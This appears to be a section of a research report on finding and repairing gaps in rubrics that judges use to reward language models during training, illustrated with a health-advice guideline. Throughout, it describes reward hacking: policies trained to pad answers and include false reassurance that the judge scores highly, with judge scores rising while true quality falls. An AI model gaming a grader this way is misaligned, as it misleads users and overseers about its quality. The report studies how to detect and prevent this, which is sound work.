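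### Gaps that the judge and the tested model share

Most of these tests rely on language models to write the answers, judge them or both. Suppose all of these models treat the false claim that regular exercise prevents blood clots as true. An attacker model won't use the claim as a defect, and if the claim appears anyway, the quality judge won't confirm that it is harmful. Several models will agree on the claim, and comparing two responses that both contain it will show no difference, so the guideline will pass every test.

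This risk was present in RubricArmor's main experiments, which used the same model as the attacker, the quality judge and the repair model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the revised rubric. People can make such errors too. Rezaei and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric rewards an answer for saying that the gas turns limewater milky. They treat the further claim that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a strength that the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that claim would reward a false statement.

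Using models from different companies may help, but they learn from much of the same text. A check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion is a better safeguard. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses tasks that the supplied evidence can't answer, so an honest response has to admit this. An attacker changes factual claims in the responses, and a program checks the claims against a record for each task. For the parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish daughter, the record could state that the message contains neither her age nor her weight. Any response that names a dose for her must be guessing, and a rubric that rewards it is faulty.

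An auditor could also adapt Fan and Yoon's training method, which pairs each prompt with a copy in which one important fact, such as the patient's age, is different. For example, the auditor could add "I'm eight weeks pregnant" to the message about the sore calf and score the same answer again. If no verdict changes, the guideline probably has no criterion that takes pregnancy into account. This check doesn't require the judge to know which medicines are unsafe in pregnancy, but somebody has to know that pregnancy matters.

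The table compares the tests. All but the last two can miss a gap that comes from a false belief the models share.

| Test | What it needs | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and repair | A draft rubric, an attacker and a quality judge | Bad answers that earn full marks, before training starts | Defects that the attacker can't think of, and bad answers that beat better ones without earning full marks |
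| Disagreement between models | Several models, many scenarios and judges | Contradictions and ambiguity where all models fail, and possible omissions where very different answers all pass | Anything the models do alike, unless a judge objects |
| Comparisons during training | A training run and responses from an older policy | New habits that the policy picks up | Faults that both responses contain |
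| Brainstorming by a model | A description of the task | Requirements that no output has broken yet | Whatever the model doesn't think of |
| Reading outputs with a model | A sample of responses | Requirements that current models often break | Rare faults |
| Checking claims against a record | Tasks for which somebody has recorded what the evidence supports | Rubrics that reward unsupported claims | Faults that a program can't check, such as burying urgent advice |
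| Changing one fact in the prompt | A person who knows which facts matter | Facts that no criterion takes into account | Errors that are wrong for every user |

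## Estimating how many gaps remain and when to stop looking

Testing a guideline produces a list of omissions but doesn't show how many remain undiscovered. An audit that stops after 16 findings may have missed 4 more or 40 more. Biologists have a similar problem when they can't count every animal in a population, and software engineers have borrowed their solution, capture-recapture.

### Counting from the overlap between two auditors

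Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If half of the next catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, the method came into software inspections in 1992. Each inspector reads the document alone, and a defect that two inspectors find counts as recaptured.

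Suppose the health company has added the criteria from the earlier steps, so its draft now has 40. Two auditors who haven't seen the earlier findings look separately for what is still missing. One finds 12 omissions and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, so together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The second auditor found 6 of the first auditor's 12, or half. If the second auditor finds half of all omissions, 10 is half of the total, so the total is 20. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the two auditors' counts and $m$ for the overlap, the formula is

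$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive it from a table with one unknown cell:

| | Second auditor found it | Second auditor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **First auditor found it** | 6 | 6 |
| **First auditor missed it** | 4 | ? |

The second auditor found half of the omissions that the first auditor found. If the two worked independently, the second should also have found half of the omissions that the first missed. The second found 4 of these, so the unknown cell, which counts the omissions both auditors missed, would also be 4.

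With such small numbers, the simple formula tends to give too high a total. An overlap of 4 would raise the estimate by 10, to 30, while an overlap of 8 would lower it by only 5, to 15. An overlap of zero would give no estimate at all. Chapman's correction reduces the first problem and removes the second:

$$\hat{N}_C = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{13 \times 11}{7} - 1 \approx 19.4$$

The usual variance formula for Chapman's estimate gives a standard error of about 3, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 14 to 25. The auditors have already found 16 gaps, so anywhere from zero to nine may remain.

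The result also depends on which findings count as the same omission. One auditor might write "nothing about stopping medicines" and the other "an answer could tell users to give up their blood thinners". If the company treats these as two omissions instead of one, the overlap falls to 5 and the estimated number of omissions not yet found rises from 3.4 to 5.8. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of rubrics written by language models, uses a sensible rule. Two criteria match if they state the same requirement about the same thing, whatever their wording.

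False alarms raise the estimate too. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which checks such estimates on references inside a computer-checked proof, points out that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the share of the other list that is correct. So if the first auditor correctly lists all 20 omissions and half of the second auditor's findings are mistaken, the estimate is 40. The company should therefore confirm each finding before counting it, especially if one of the auditors is a language model.

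### Which way the estimate errs

The formulas assume that the auditors work independently. Auditors who compare notes or learned the job from the same person tend to find the same omissions, as do two runs of the same language model, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Giving each auditor a separate speciality, such as medicines or tone, may help to find omissions, as in some of the inspection experiments, but it makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

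The formulas also assume that every omission is equally easy to find. When some are much easier than others, both auditors find the easy ones, and the large overlap makes it look as if little is left. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated this with 30 defects and two inspectors, each with a 72% chance of finding each of 10 easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, the pair found about 12 defects, and the median Chapman estimate of the total was 14. That estimate implied that about two defects remained, when there were about 18.

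Inspectors of different ability cause little trouble for Chapman's formula, so an expert can work with a novice. But the formula can badly underestimate the total when both inspectors are weak. If each finds only two of 30 defects and they have none in common, it gives a total of 8. Both inspectors must also read the same version of the guideline, because the second can't find an omission that somebody fixed after the first reading.

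For labelling guidelines, the most serious problem is probably that some gaps are harder to find than others. Almost anyone might notice that a health guideline lacks a criterion on doses, but far fewer people would think of runners who believe that exercise prevents blood clots. If neither auditor could have thought of an omission, it has no effect on the overlap between their findings, so the estimate leaves it out.

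Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions of AI agents were missing from every log. The estimates were good under some conditions and badly wrong under others, and nothing in the results showed which were which. Theodoro therefore recommends checking the conditions by reviewing how a system is set up. For a guideline, that means asking who the auditors were, what they had read and whether they talked to each other.

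### Accuracy on requirements documents

The most relevant test is in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), which used data from 25 professionals at NASA who had inspected requirements for satellite ground software, a cash machine and a parking garage. Each document contained between 15 and 29 known defects, including omissions. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

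Most estimates were too low. The three steadiest estimators had median errors of 36% to 52% below the true number with two inspectors, and 28% to 34% below with three. With four or more, estimators that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues advise against using capture-recapture with fewer than four inspectors unless it has already worked in the same setting.

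For four or five experienced inspectors, they recommend the jackknife estimator. Its simplest version is

$$\hat{N}_J = D + \frac{k-1}{k} f_1,$$

where $k$ is the number of inspectors, $D$ is the number of different defects they found, and $f_1$ is the number that only one of them found. Many defects with a single finder suggest that others have none. If four auditors find 22 omissions and only one person found each of 8 of them, the estimate is 22 + ¾ × 8 = 28.

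Briand and colleagues tried to correct low estimates by multiplying them by a fixed factor based on past errors, but this didn't work. For two inspectors using the jackknife, the correction almost quadrupled the variance, leaving estimates far too high for some documents and still too low for others.

Even these results may overstate how well the method would work on labelling guidelines. The "true" number included only defects that somebody had eventually found. The counts also mixed omissions with other defects, such as incorrect facts, which a reader can see on the page. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used requirements documents with naturally occurring defects and found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. It still found the estimates useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

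A rough estimate can be good enough for deciding when to stop looking. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe a rule for accepting a document once inspectors have found a set share of its estimated defects. They set the threshold at 57%, the average share of defects that code inspections found in an earlier review, or at 70% for a more demanding standard. If inspectors find 20 of 30 defects but the estimated total is 24, they will think they have found 83% when they have found 67%, but both figures pass the 57% threshold.

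Across 48 simulated scenarios, using Chapman's estimate to decide whether to reinspect was usually better than never reinspecting, but in many scenarios the decision was right less than 70% of the time. In the scenario with 10 easy and 20 hard defects, it was right only 2% of the time at the lower threshold. The inspectors had typically found only about 41% of the defects, yet they nearly always stopped under this rule.

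### Deleting criteria on purpose

Another way to measure an audit is to remove some criteria from the guidelines on purpose and count how many the auditors notice are missing. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed this method for software testing in 1972. It is called seeding because the tester plants known defects among the real ones.

Suppose somebody deletes ten of the 40 criteria in the health company's draft before giving copies to the two auditors. Together, the auditors recover 8 of the ten, in addition to the 16 real omissions. If they find real omissions at the same rate, the total number of real omissions is

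$$\frac{\text{real omissions found}}{\text{share of deleted criteria recovered}} = \frac{16}{8/10} = 20.$$

Ten deletions don't measure the rate precisely. Recovering 8 of 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, which puts the total between 16 and 36. A company with thousands of rubrics could delete one criterion from each of 500 and measure a model auditor's rate to within a few percentage points.

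But a precise rate is still wrong if deleted criteria are easier to find than real omissions, and there are good reasons to expect this. Someone has already thought of each deleted criterion, so another person with similar training may well think of it too. Auditors may remember it from an earlier version. A deletion can also leave traces, such as a goal in the traceability table with no criterion beside it, or weights that no longer add up to 100. Briand and colleagues cite the same objection from work on software reliability, where seeded defects were much easier to find than natural ones.

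If the auditors recover 80% of deleted criteria but find only 40% of real omissions, the true total is 40, and 24 remain instead of 4. Seeding and capture-recapture both gave a total of 20 in this example, but their agreement is weak evidence for that total because hard omissions make both estimates too low.

Careful seeding can reduce the problem. It is better to delete criteria that the company added after an incident than obvious ones such as "is polite", and to edit the surrounding text so that no traces remain. The company must restore the deleted criteria after the audit. It should also calculate separate recovery rates for different kinds of criteria. Suppose the auditors recover all five deleted presence-based criteria but only three of the five absence-based ones. Their 16 real findings consist of 10 presence-based and 6 absence-based criteria. The estimated total is then 10 of each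 kind, so the four remaining omissions are probably all absence-based.

### Whether anyone has tried this on reward labelling

No one appears to have published a case of using capture-recapture or seeding to estimate how many criteria a reward-labelling guideline lacks. Theodoro lists some related uses on AI systems. One estimates how complete a language model's security audit is. Another counts labelling errors with several model judges, but its intervals were too wide to be more useful than a plain count.

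The closest work on rubrics doesn't estimate how many criteria are still missing. *Rubricon* asks a reviewer what is missing from a response written to satisfy the rubric, then turns valid answers into new criteria. Its instructions warn that a flagged gap may matter only for one way of solving the problem, which is a useful check against false alarms. *The Coverage Selection Gap* measures how many criteria from a reference list a generated rubric recovers, much as seeding does. In one task, 24 of the 30 criteria still missed required numerical figures, which suggests that some rubric criteria are also harder to find than others.

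Parveen and colleagues' experiment with deleted categories of requirements also resembles seeding. GPT-5.1 detected missing categories much more reliably than thinly covered ones, so a company that seeds gaps by deleting whole topics would probably overestimate how well its auditors find thin coverage.

A company could test these methods by recording its estimate of the remaining omissions before release, then counting the omissions found over the following year. That count would still be incomplete, but if it reached 15, an estimate of 4 would clearly have been too low.

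### What spacecraft teams found after launch

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory records every surprise during testing and flight, and these records show how long missing requirements keep appearing. Lutz and Mikulski studied 463 reports from late testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, launched in 2003. In 46 cases, engineers discovered a missing or incomplete requirement and changed the flight software.

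An earlier paper, Lutz and Mikulski's *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, covers the first 326 reports, of which 35 led to such a change. If the researchers classified both sets in the same way, the next 137 reports produced another 11, and the share fell only from about 11% to 8%. The reports were therefore still revealing missing requirements as launch approached.

Testing doesn't find every gap. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined 189 critical anomaly reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. Engineers changed the flight software in 44 cases, and 11 of those changes involved new requirements. None corrected an existing requirement. Of the 11, seven dealt with rare events, such as debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft, and four compensated for hardware problems, such as a solar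 panel that wouldn't open properly. In another seven cases, the teams met a newly discovered requirement by changing an operating procedure.

Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how better work during development could have prevented the 11 software changes, although they recommend thorough hazard analysis. Capture-recapture undercounts omissions like the ones behind these changes, because they involve circumstances that hardly anyone would think of. The figures don't show how many requirements were missing in total, since a gap appears in the records only after something has gone wrong or surprised someone.

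A health company may learn even less from its users. Spacecraft engineers watch for unexpected behaviour and report it, but a runner who stays at home because of a falsely reassuring answer probably doesn't know it was wrong.

### A rule for stopping

Another round of auditing is worthwhile if the omissions it is likely to find would cost more to leave in place than the round costs:

$$p \times R \times h > c$$

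Here $R$ is the estimated number of remaining omissions, $p$ is the share of them that another round would find, $h$ is the average loss from leaving one in place, and $c$ is the effort the round takes. Suppose six omissions remain, a round would find half of them, and each would otherwise take 60 hours to repair after release. The round would save 180 hours of repairs, so a round that takes 100 hours is worthwhile. If only three omissions remained, the same round would save 90 hours, which is less than it takes, and the company should stop.

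Two of these numbers can't be trusted on their own. $R$ is usually too low, and an average cost hides the one omission that could kill somebody. A practical rule should therefore require all of the following:

1. **Enough found.** At least four independent auditors have read the same version, and the audit has found a share of omissions that the company chose in advance, even after raising the estimated total by a fifth to allow for the usual error.
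2. **Nothing serious in the latest round.** None of its findings could lead to a loss listed in the hazard analysis.
3. **A plan for what remains.** Somebody is responsible for looking for omissions after release and has the authority to reopen the audit.

The company's two auditors don't meet the first condition, even though they appear to have found 16 of about 19 omissions. The company therefore gives the same draft to two more people. The four find 22 omissions in total, which is more than the first estimate. Eight of these were found by only one person, so the jackknife estimate is 28, or about 34 after adding 20%. The four have found about 65% of that larger estimate, so a company that had chosen a 70% threshold would continue. It would have to continue anyway, because one omission could let answers tell users to stop taking blood thinners.

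After the company repairs the draft, four new auditors find five more omissions, only one of which was found by a single auditor. The estimated total for this round is 5.75, or about 7 after adding 20%. The audit has now found 27 of an estimated 29 omissions. None of the latest five could injure anyone, but this is limited reassurance, because even if nearly half of all such omissions were dangerous, there would be a 5% chance that all five were harmless. The two estimated to remain may also be harder to find and more serious.

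The 70% threshold in this example comes from what good software inspections achieve, which has little to do with what is safe for patients. A company should set a higher threshold where an omission could injure someone, and a lower one might be reasonable for a guideline on cover letters.

The monitoring plan can start with the comparison that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Judges who don't have the rubric regularly score a sample of answers, and somebody investigates if their scores fall while the rubric scores rise. The sample should include extra answers to messages that mention danger signs, since ordinary sampling would take a long time to find a rare fault.

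The plan should also cover near misses. In the flight records that Lutz and Mikulski studied, some new requirements came from incidents that a spacecraft's protective software had already brought under control. Similarly, whenever the health company's filter removes a dangerous dose, somebody should check whether the guideline would have rewarded it. Annotators should report scores that surprise them, even if the scores turn out to be correct, because their surprise may reveal a misunderstanding that others share.

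Lutz and Mikulski recommend that when mistakes would be severe, newly discovered requirements be built into the software rather than left to a procedure, since people don't always follow procedures. For the health company, that means adding a criterion instead of a notice asking users to check every dose. The company should also look for the same omission in its other guidelines. A single report of serious harm should reopen the audit, however high the estimated share of omissions already found.

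## Repairing the guideline without creating new defects

A new criterion can describe exactly the fault that an audit found and still leave the bad answer with the higher reward. Under the original health guideline, the short, true answer about the sore calf scores 0.6 because it meets three of the five criteria, while the long answer with the false reassurance scores 1.0. The obvious repair is to add a sixth criterion, "The response contains no false statement". The team still has to decide how much weight to give it and whether meeting other criteria can make up for failing it.

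### How much a new criterion has to weigh

Suppose the new criterion has weight $w$ and the other five keep a weight of 1. The short answer meets it and the long answer doesn't, so their rewards are

$$r_{\text{short}} = \frac{3+w}{5+w}, \qquad r_{\text{long}} = \frac{5}{5+w}.$$

The denominators are the same, so the short answer wins only if $3 + w > 5$, or $w > 2$. With a weight of 1, the wrong answer stays ahead by 0.83 to 0.67, as in the RubricArmor example. At 2 the answers tie, and at 3 the short answer leads by 0.75 to 0.63.

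The threshold is 2 because the long answer meets two more of the old criteria than the short one, but it can be much higher in a longer rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) train policies on medical rubrics that average about 30 criteria and have as many as 67. If a long answer meets 12 more of these than a short one, and each has a weight of 1, a criterion against false statements needs a weight above 12. Setting the weight by testing is therefore safer than giving every serious fault the same weight. The auditor can raise it until each good answer in the test set scores higher than its bad counterpart.

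Too much weight instead leads training to favour replies that make no claims. At the earlier error rate of 5% per claim, an answer with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of containing no error. If $w$ is 5 and the answer meets every other criterion, it earns 0.68 on average. The reply "I'm sorry to hear that, and I hope it feels better soon" earns 0.70, because it is polite and clearly laid out and makes no claims that could be wrong.

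A narrower criterion avoids most of this. "The response contains no false reason to delay or avoid care" does not penalize harmless slips, such as the wrong name for a calf muscle. If only one long answer in 50 breaks this criterion and its weight stays the same, long answers earn 0.99 on average.

The team could also lower the other weights. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare designing a reward to writing an employment contract, and draw on a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can therefore work better, even though test scores are easy to measure.

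In the health guideline, causes and warning signs are the easily measured tasks. Lowering their weights to 0.4 each shrinks the long answer's lead to 0.8 points, so a truth criterion with a weight of 1 is enough to overturn it. However, the policy is then rewarded less for explaining what may be wrong. This may be acceptable when the judge is poor at spotting false claims, because an unreliable criterion shouldn't carry a large weight.

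Changing the weights can't replace a missing criterion. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a policy trained with reweighted medical rubrics scored 25.3 on the held-out physician criteria, about the same as the 26.0 with the usual weights.

### Penalties, conditions, priority rules and overall ratings

A new criterion is only one way to make the false reassurance cost something. These are the scores under several repairs:

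| Repair | Short, true answer | Long answer with a false reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| New criterion, weight 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| New criterion, weight 3 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Penalty of 3 points | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| No credit for anything unless the response is free of false statements | 0.60 | 0 |
| Priority rule that puts truth first | Ranks first | Ranks second |
| Overall-quality rating | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

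**A penalty** subtracts points for a fault, while the total in the denominator stays at 5. It must also exceed 2 points to change the order. GRPO usually divides the differences between rewards by their standard deviation, so a 3-point penalty and a new 3-point criterion train the policy identically in most cases. They differ at the bottom of the scale, because the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raises negative scores to zero, so an answer already at zero loses nothing more for another falsehood.

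**A condition for credit**, such as containing no false statements, needs no weight and works however many other criteria the answer meets. But if the judge wrongly flags a statement as false, a sound answer loses its whole reward. A strict condition can also give every answer in a comparison the same score, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. If one answer in ten is free of errors and GRPO compares eight at a time, all eight fail in 43% of comparisons.

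Fan and Yoon use a softer condition in MetaRubric. The judge rates from 0 to 1 how well the evidence supports the response's claims as a whole, and the rubric score can't exceed that rating. The method then multiplies the result by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the lowest of three ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. If the long answer gets 0.5 for support and 0.4 for $Q$, its reward falls from 1.0 to 0.35. Removing both the support cap and similar checks on each criterion lowered the trained policy's score by 1.22 points on hard health questions and 2.59 on questions about dental X-rays. Both figures come from single training runs, so the effect may be smaller than it looks.

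**A priority rule** is easiest to use when annotators compare whole responses. It might tell them to prefer a response without a false reason to delay care, whatever else the responses contain. The October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a related rule, a "chain of command" that governs how the model reconciles conflicting instructions. In a weighted sum, strict priority requires a weight larger than all the lower criteria combined. Here that means a weight above 5, which brings back the incentive to say nothing. A priority rule also ranks only the criteria already in the guideline, so it can't make up for a missing one.

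An overall-quality rating can reflect such a fault, but it doesn't record why an answer lost marks, and how well it works varies by subject. In medicine, one rating for the whole rubric worked about as well as the best method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for that method. The researchers' explanation is that science criteria demand whole derivations, and a long list of such criteria overburdens the judge.

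### Protocol-level rubrics

The best method in that comparison is ProRubric, which the same paper introduced in September 2026. It stops easy criteria from making up for critical ones. A language model sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five sections that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, deciding on tests and deciding where the patient should go. It then rewrites each section as a single description and adds a failure clause, which names something that voids the section whatever else the response contains. The judge returns one verdict for each section, which passes only if every criterion in it holds and the failure clause doesn't apply. Each section carries the combined weight of its criteria, and the reward is

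$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{total weight of the sections that pass}}{\text{total weight of all sections}}.$$

The health guideline could have three sections: causes and warning signs (weight 2), when to see a doctor (weight 1), and politeness and layout (weight 2). Suppose only the section on seeing a doctor has a failure clause against false reassurance. The long answer gets no points for that section and scores 0.8, which still beats the short answer's 0.6. If the section on causes has the clause too, the long answer scores 0.4 and ranks below the short one. But if all five criteria form one section, both answers score 0, because the long answer triggers the clause and the short one names no causes.

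The researchers ran into the last problem when they merged all the sections into one. In about two-thirds of GRPO's comparisons, every response had the same reward. The merged version still scored as well on the held-out physician criteria, but covered less of the prompt-specific criteria.

With the normal sections, the 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 36.8 on the held-out criteria, compared with 26.0 under the weighted sum. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached 45.8, compared with 29.5. The smaller policy's score on the prompt-specific criteria also rose, from 32.1 to 35.0, so the gain didn't come from learning less. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

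Before training, the failure clauses worked as intended. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised its reward by 0.3 points under the weighted sum but lowered it by 5.8 under ProRubric. The clauses mattered less in training, where removing them cut the held-out score only from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

ProRubric leaves two faults in place. First, it still adds up the section scores, so extra material still raises the reward. The smaller policy's responses ran to 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, and its score of 36.8 is far below the untrained model's 54.1. Second, a person or model still has to come up with each failure clause. A clause against delaying urgent care won't catch an invented dose of aspirin, so finding missing criteria is as necessary as before.

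### Rubric dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues proposed a different remedy, rubric dropout, in August 2026. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria from the reward, keeping at least three, so that no single trick is rewarded every time. One such trick is to open every answer with a tidy summary, which can satisfy "well organised" on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains. The method scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, and testing uses the full rubric.

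They trained policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policies on separate medical and science benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest policy's medical score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same responses kept rising to 72%. These are the stronger judge's average scores for that policy size between steps 400 and 600:

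| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave 27.7%, slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what matters. Giving more weight to criteria on which the responses differ did worse still, at 27.0%.

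Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all require clear headings and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. The researchers therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Most of these results come from one training run each, and the scores varied in the only setting that was repeated. For the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, dropping half the criteria raised the score from 23.2% to 26.2% in one run, but a second run with the same settings reached only 23.1%. The 2.8-point gain from dropping similar criteria together was measured against that weaker run. The larger improvements in science are more convincing, but they also need repeating.

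Dropout doesn't change the rubric's text, so a missing criterion stays missing. Suppose training keeps three of the health guideline's five criteria at each step. The long answer with the false reassurance gets full marks on all ten possible sets of three. The short answer ties with it only on the set that leaves out both causes and warning signs, so the dangerous answer scores higher on the other nine.

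Dropout can even undo a repair. If the company adds a criterion against false reassurance and then drops half the criteria at random at each step, the new one is absent from about half the steps, and at those steps the reward favours the dangerous answer again. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention exempting critical criteria from dropout but haven't tested it. A company that uses dropout should probably exempt them anyway.

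The method is better suited to errors made by the judge. In science, the share of criteria that the training judge passed but the stronger judge failed dropped from 37.3% to 29.5% for the largest policy.

### Longer instructions and better examples

Many repairs add words. During MetaRubric's training on health questions, a model clarified what counted as meeting each criterion, and the average criterion grew from 40.8 to 46.3 words. The best experiment on human annotators suggests that more detail does not produce better labels.

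In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), 156 annotators from professional labelling companies and 708 crowdworkers outlined surgical instruments in 14,040 images. Some received a minimal text, others received an extended text with fuller descriptions, counterexamples and unusual cases, and a third group received the extended text with pictures.

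The extended text alone made no statistically significant difference. Adding pictures cut severe errors, in which the outline missed the instrument completely, by a median of 33.9% across the five labelling providers. The improvement was mainly in difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. Using professionals instead of crowdworkers mattered even more, with odds of a severe error about 11 times lower.

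Annotators had expected longer text to help. In a survey of 298 professionals, they also named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work. Their opinion is good evidence that something is wrong with the instructions, but it doesn't show which repair will work.

For response labelling, the nearest equivalent of a picture is probably a complete example response with the correct verdict. A guideline could show the long answer about the calf, highlight the sentence about runners and explain why it fails. This analogy is untested. The extended text described counterexamples in words without any benefit, so an example response, which is also text, might not help either. Model judges may also respond differently, as Claude Opus 5 did when expert rules made it much better at finding defects in requirements.

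The examples need to be difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the latest version of the spec have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. An example in the health guideline where the response tells a user to drink bleach would have the same fault. A useful pair of responses would differ only in one plausible but false sentence.

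### After the change: versions, old failures and old labels

Once the guideline changes, nobody can interpret a score without knowing which version produced it. Suppose a policy writes only short, true answers like the one about the calf. Its average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.75 when the company adds the truth criterion with a weight of 3, although the policy's behaviour hasn't changed. Each label should therefore record the versions of the guideline and the judge. The company also needs a change log that gives the reason for each edit, the finding behind it and the goal it serves.

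Such a log should cover changes of priority as well as wording. The log for OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec records that a principle about controlling side effects became a user-level principle, which users can override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, which readers could easily have missed if they compared only the principle's wording.

The next step is to rescore old failures. The company should keep every response that has exposed a gap, together with a good response to the same prompt, and score all of them after each edit. Each bad response should still score lower than the good one, and sound responses shouldn't have lost marks for no reason. The test should also include responses that nobody used when writing the repair. MetaRubric accepts a rewritten criterion only if the change improves agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out responses and a separate review confirms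 that the requirement's meaning hasn't changed.

Old labels come last. When a judge scores new responses during training, there may be few to worry about. But a company may still have stored comparisons that train a reward model, examples that calibrate the judge, and answer keys for release tests. How much of this needs relabelling depends on what changed:

| Change | What remains valid | What to do with old labels |
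|---|---|---|
| New weights, or a condition based on an existing criterion | Every verdict | Recalculate the scores |
| A new criterion | Every existing verdict | Get one new verdict for each response |
| A reworded criterion | Verdicts on the other criteria | Judge the reworded criterion again |
| Any of these, when labels are rankings or single ratings | Possibly nothing | Rank or rate again where the change could matter |

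A company that has kept only rankings can't tell which of them would change under the repaired guideline, so it is worth storing the verdict on each criterion as well as the total.

Comparing the new criterion's weight with the old score margins can reduce the work further. If the new criterion has a weight of 3, it can reverse a stored comparison only when the winner led by less than 3 points under the old criteria. The two answers about the calf were 2 points apart, so they need a new verdict. An answer that led by 4 points would still win even if it failed the new criterion.

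For the rest, the company can check a random sample first. If 300 stored winners all meet the new criterion, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. That may be good enough for a criterion about layout. But in a collection of 100,000 comparisons, a 1% failure rate could still mean 1,000 rewards for false reassurance, so the company should relabel everything that mentions a danger sign. These rules follow from how the scores work, and there seems to be no published trial of when relabelling is worth its cost.

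Relabelling also doesn't repair a model that has already trained on the old rewards. The company has to train it again, or at least continue training under the new version, and then repeat the release tests.

### Contracts, rules and judgement

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give reasons to expect this work will never be finished. A complete contract would state what each party must do and receive in every possible circumstance. But people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate, or to let a judge decide once more is known. Reward designers face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

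Human contracts work despite their gaps because they come with implied terms. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that courts, employers and ordinary people would blame whoever broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult outside norms like these. They don't suggest simply programming the norms in, because the norms change with context. Breaking the vase would be acceptable if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, though perhaps not if the vase was sacred.

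The comparison is limited because the worker may lose pay, a job or a good reputation, and may also feel guilty, whereas a policy in training has only its reward. An implied term therefore affects the policy only if the judge enforces it. This means a guideline that relies on judgement relies on the judge's, at least until training has produced a policy with good judgement of its own.

OpenAI's Model Spec has moved somewhat in this direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It says that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update removes much of the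 detailed style guidance but keeps a chain of command for resolving conflicts.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models goes further and explains the reasons behind its guidance so that the model can apply them to new situations. Mowshowitz still sees the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue, and he thinks the update may have widened this difference. The choice between rules and values is one of degree, since the Model Spec has values as well as many rules.

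The case for explicit criteria is that people can check them. Two auditors can check a response against "says when to see a doctor" and agree on whether the judge applied the criterion correctly. If they disagree, they know which words to discuss. A company can also trace the criterion to a goal, change it and measure the effect. None of this is possible with a judge that only outputs a preference. Judgement can also go wrong while sounding principled. For example, the new Model Spec warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants.

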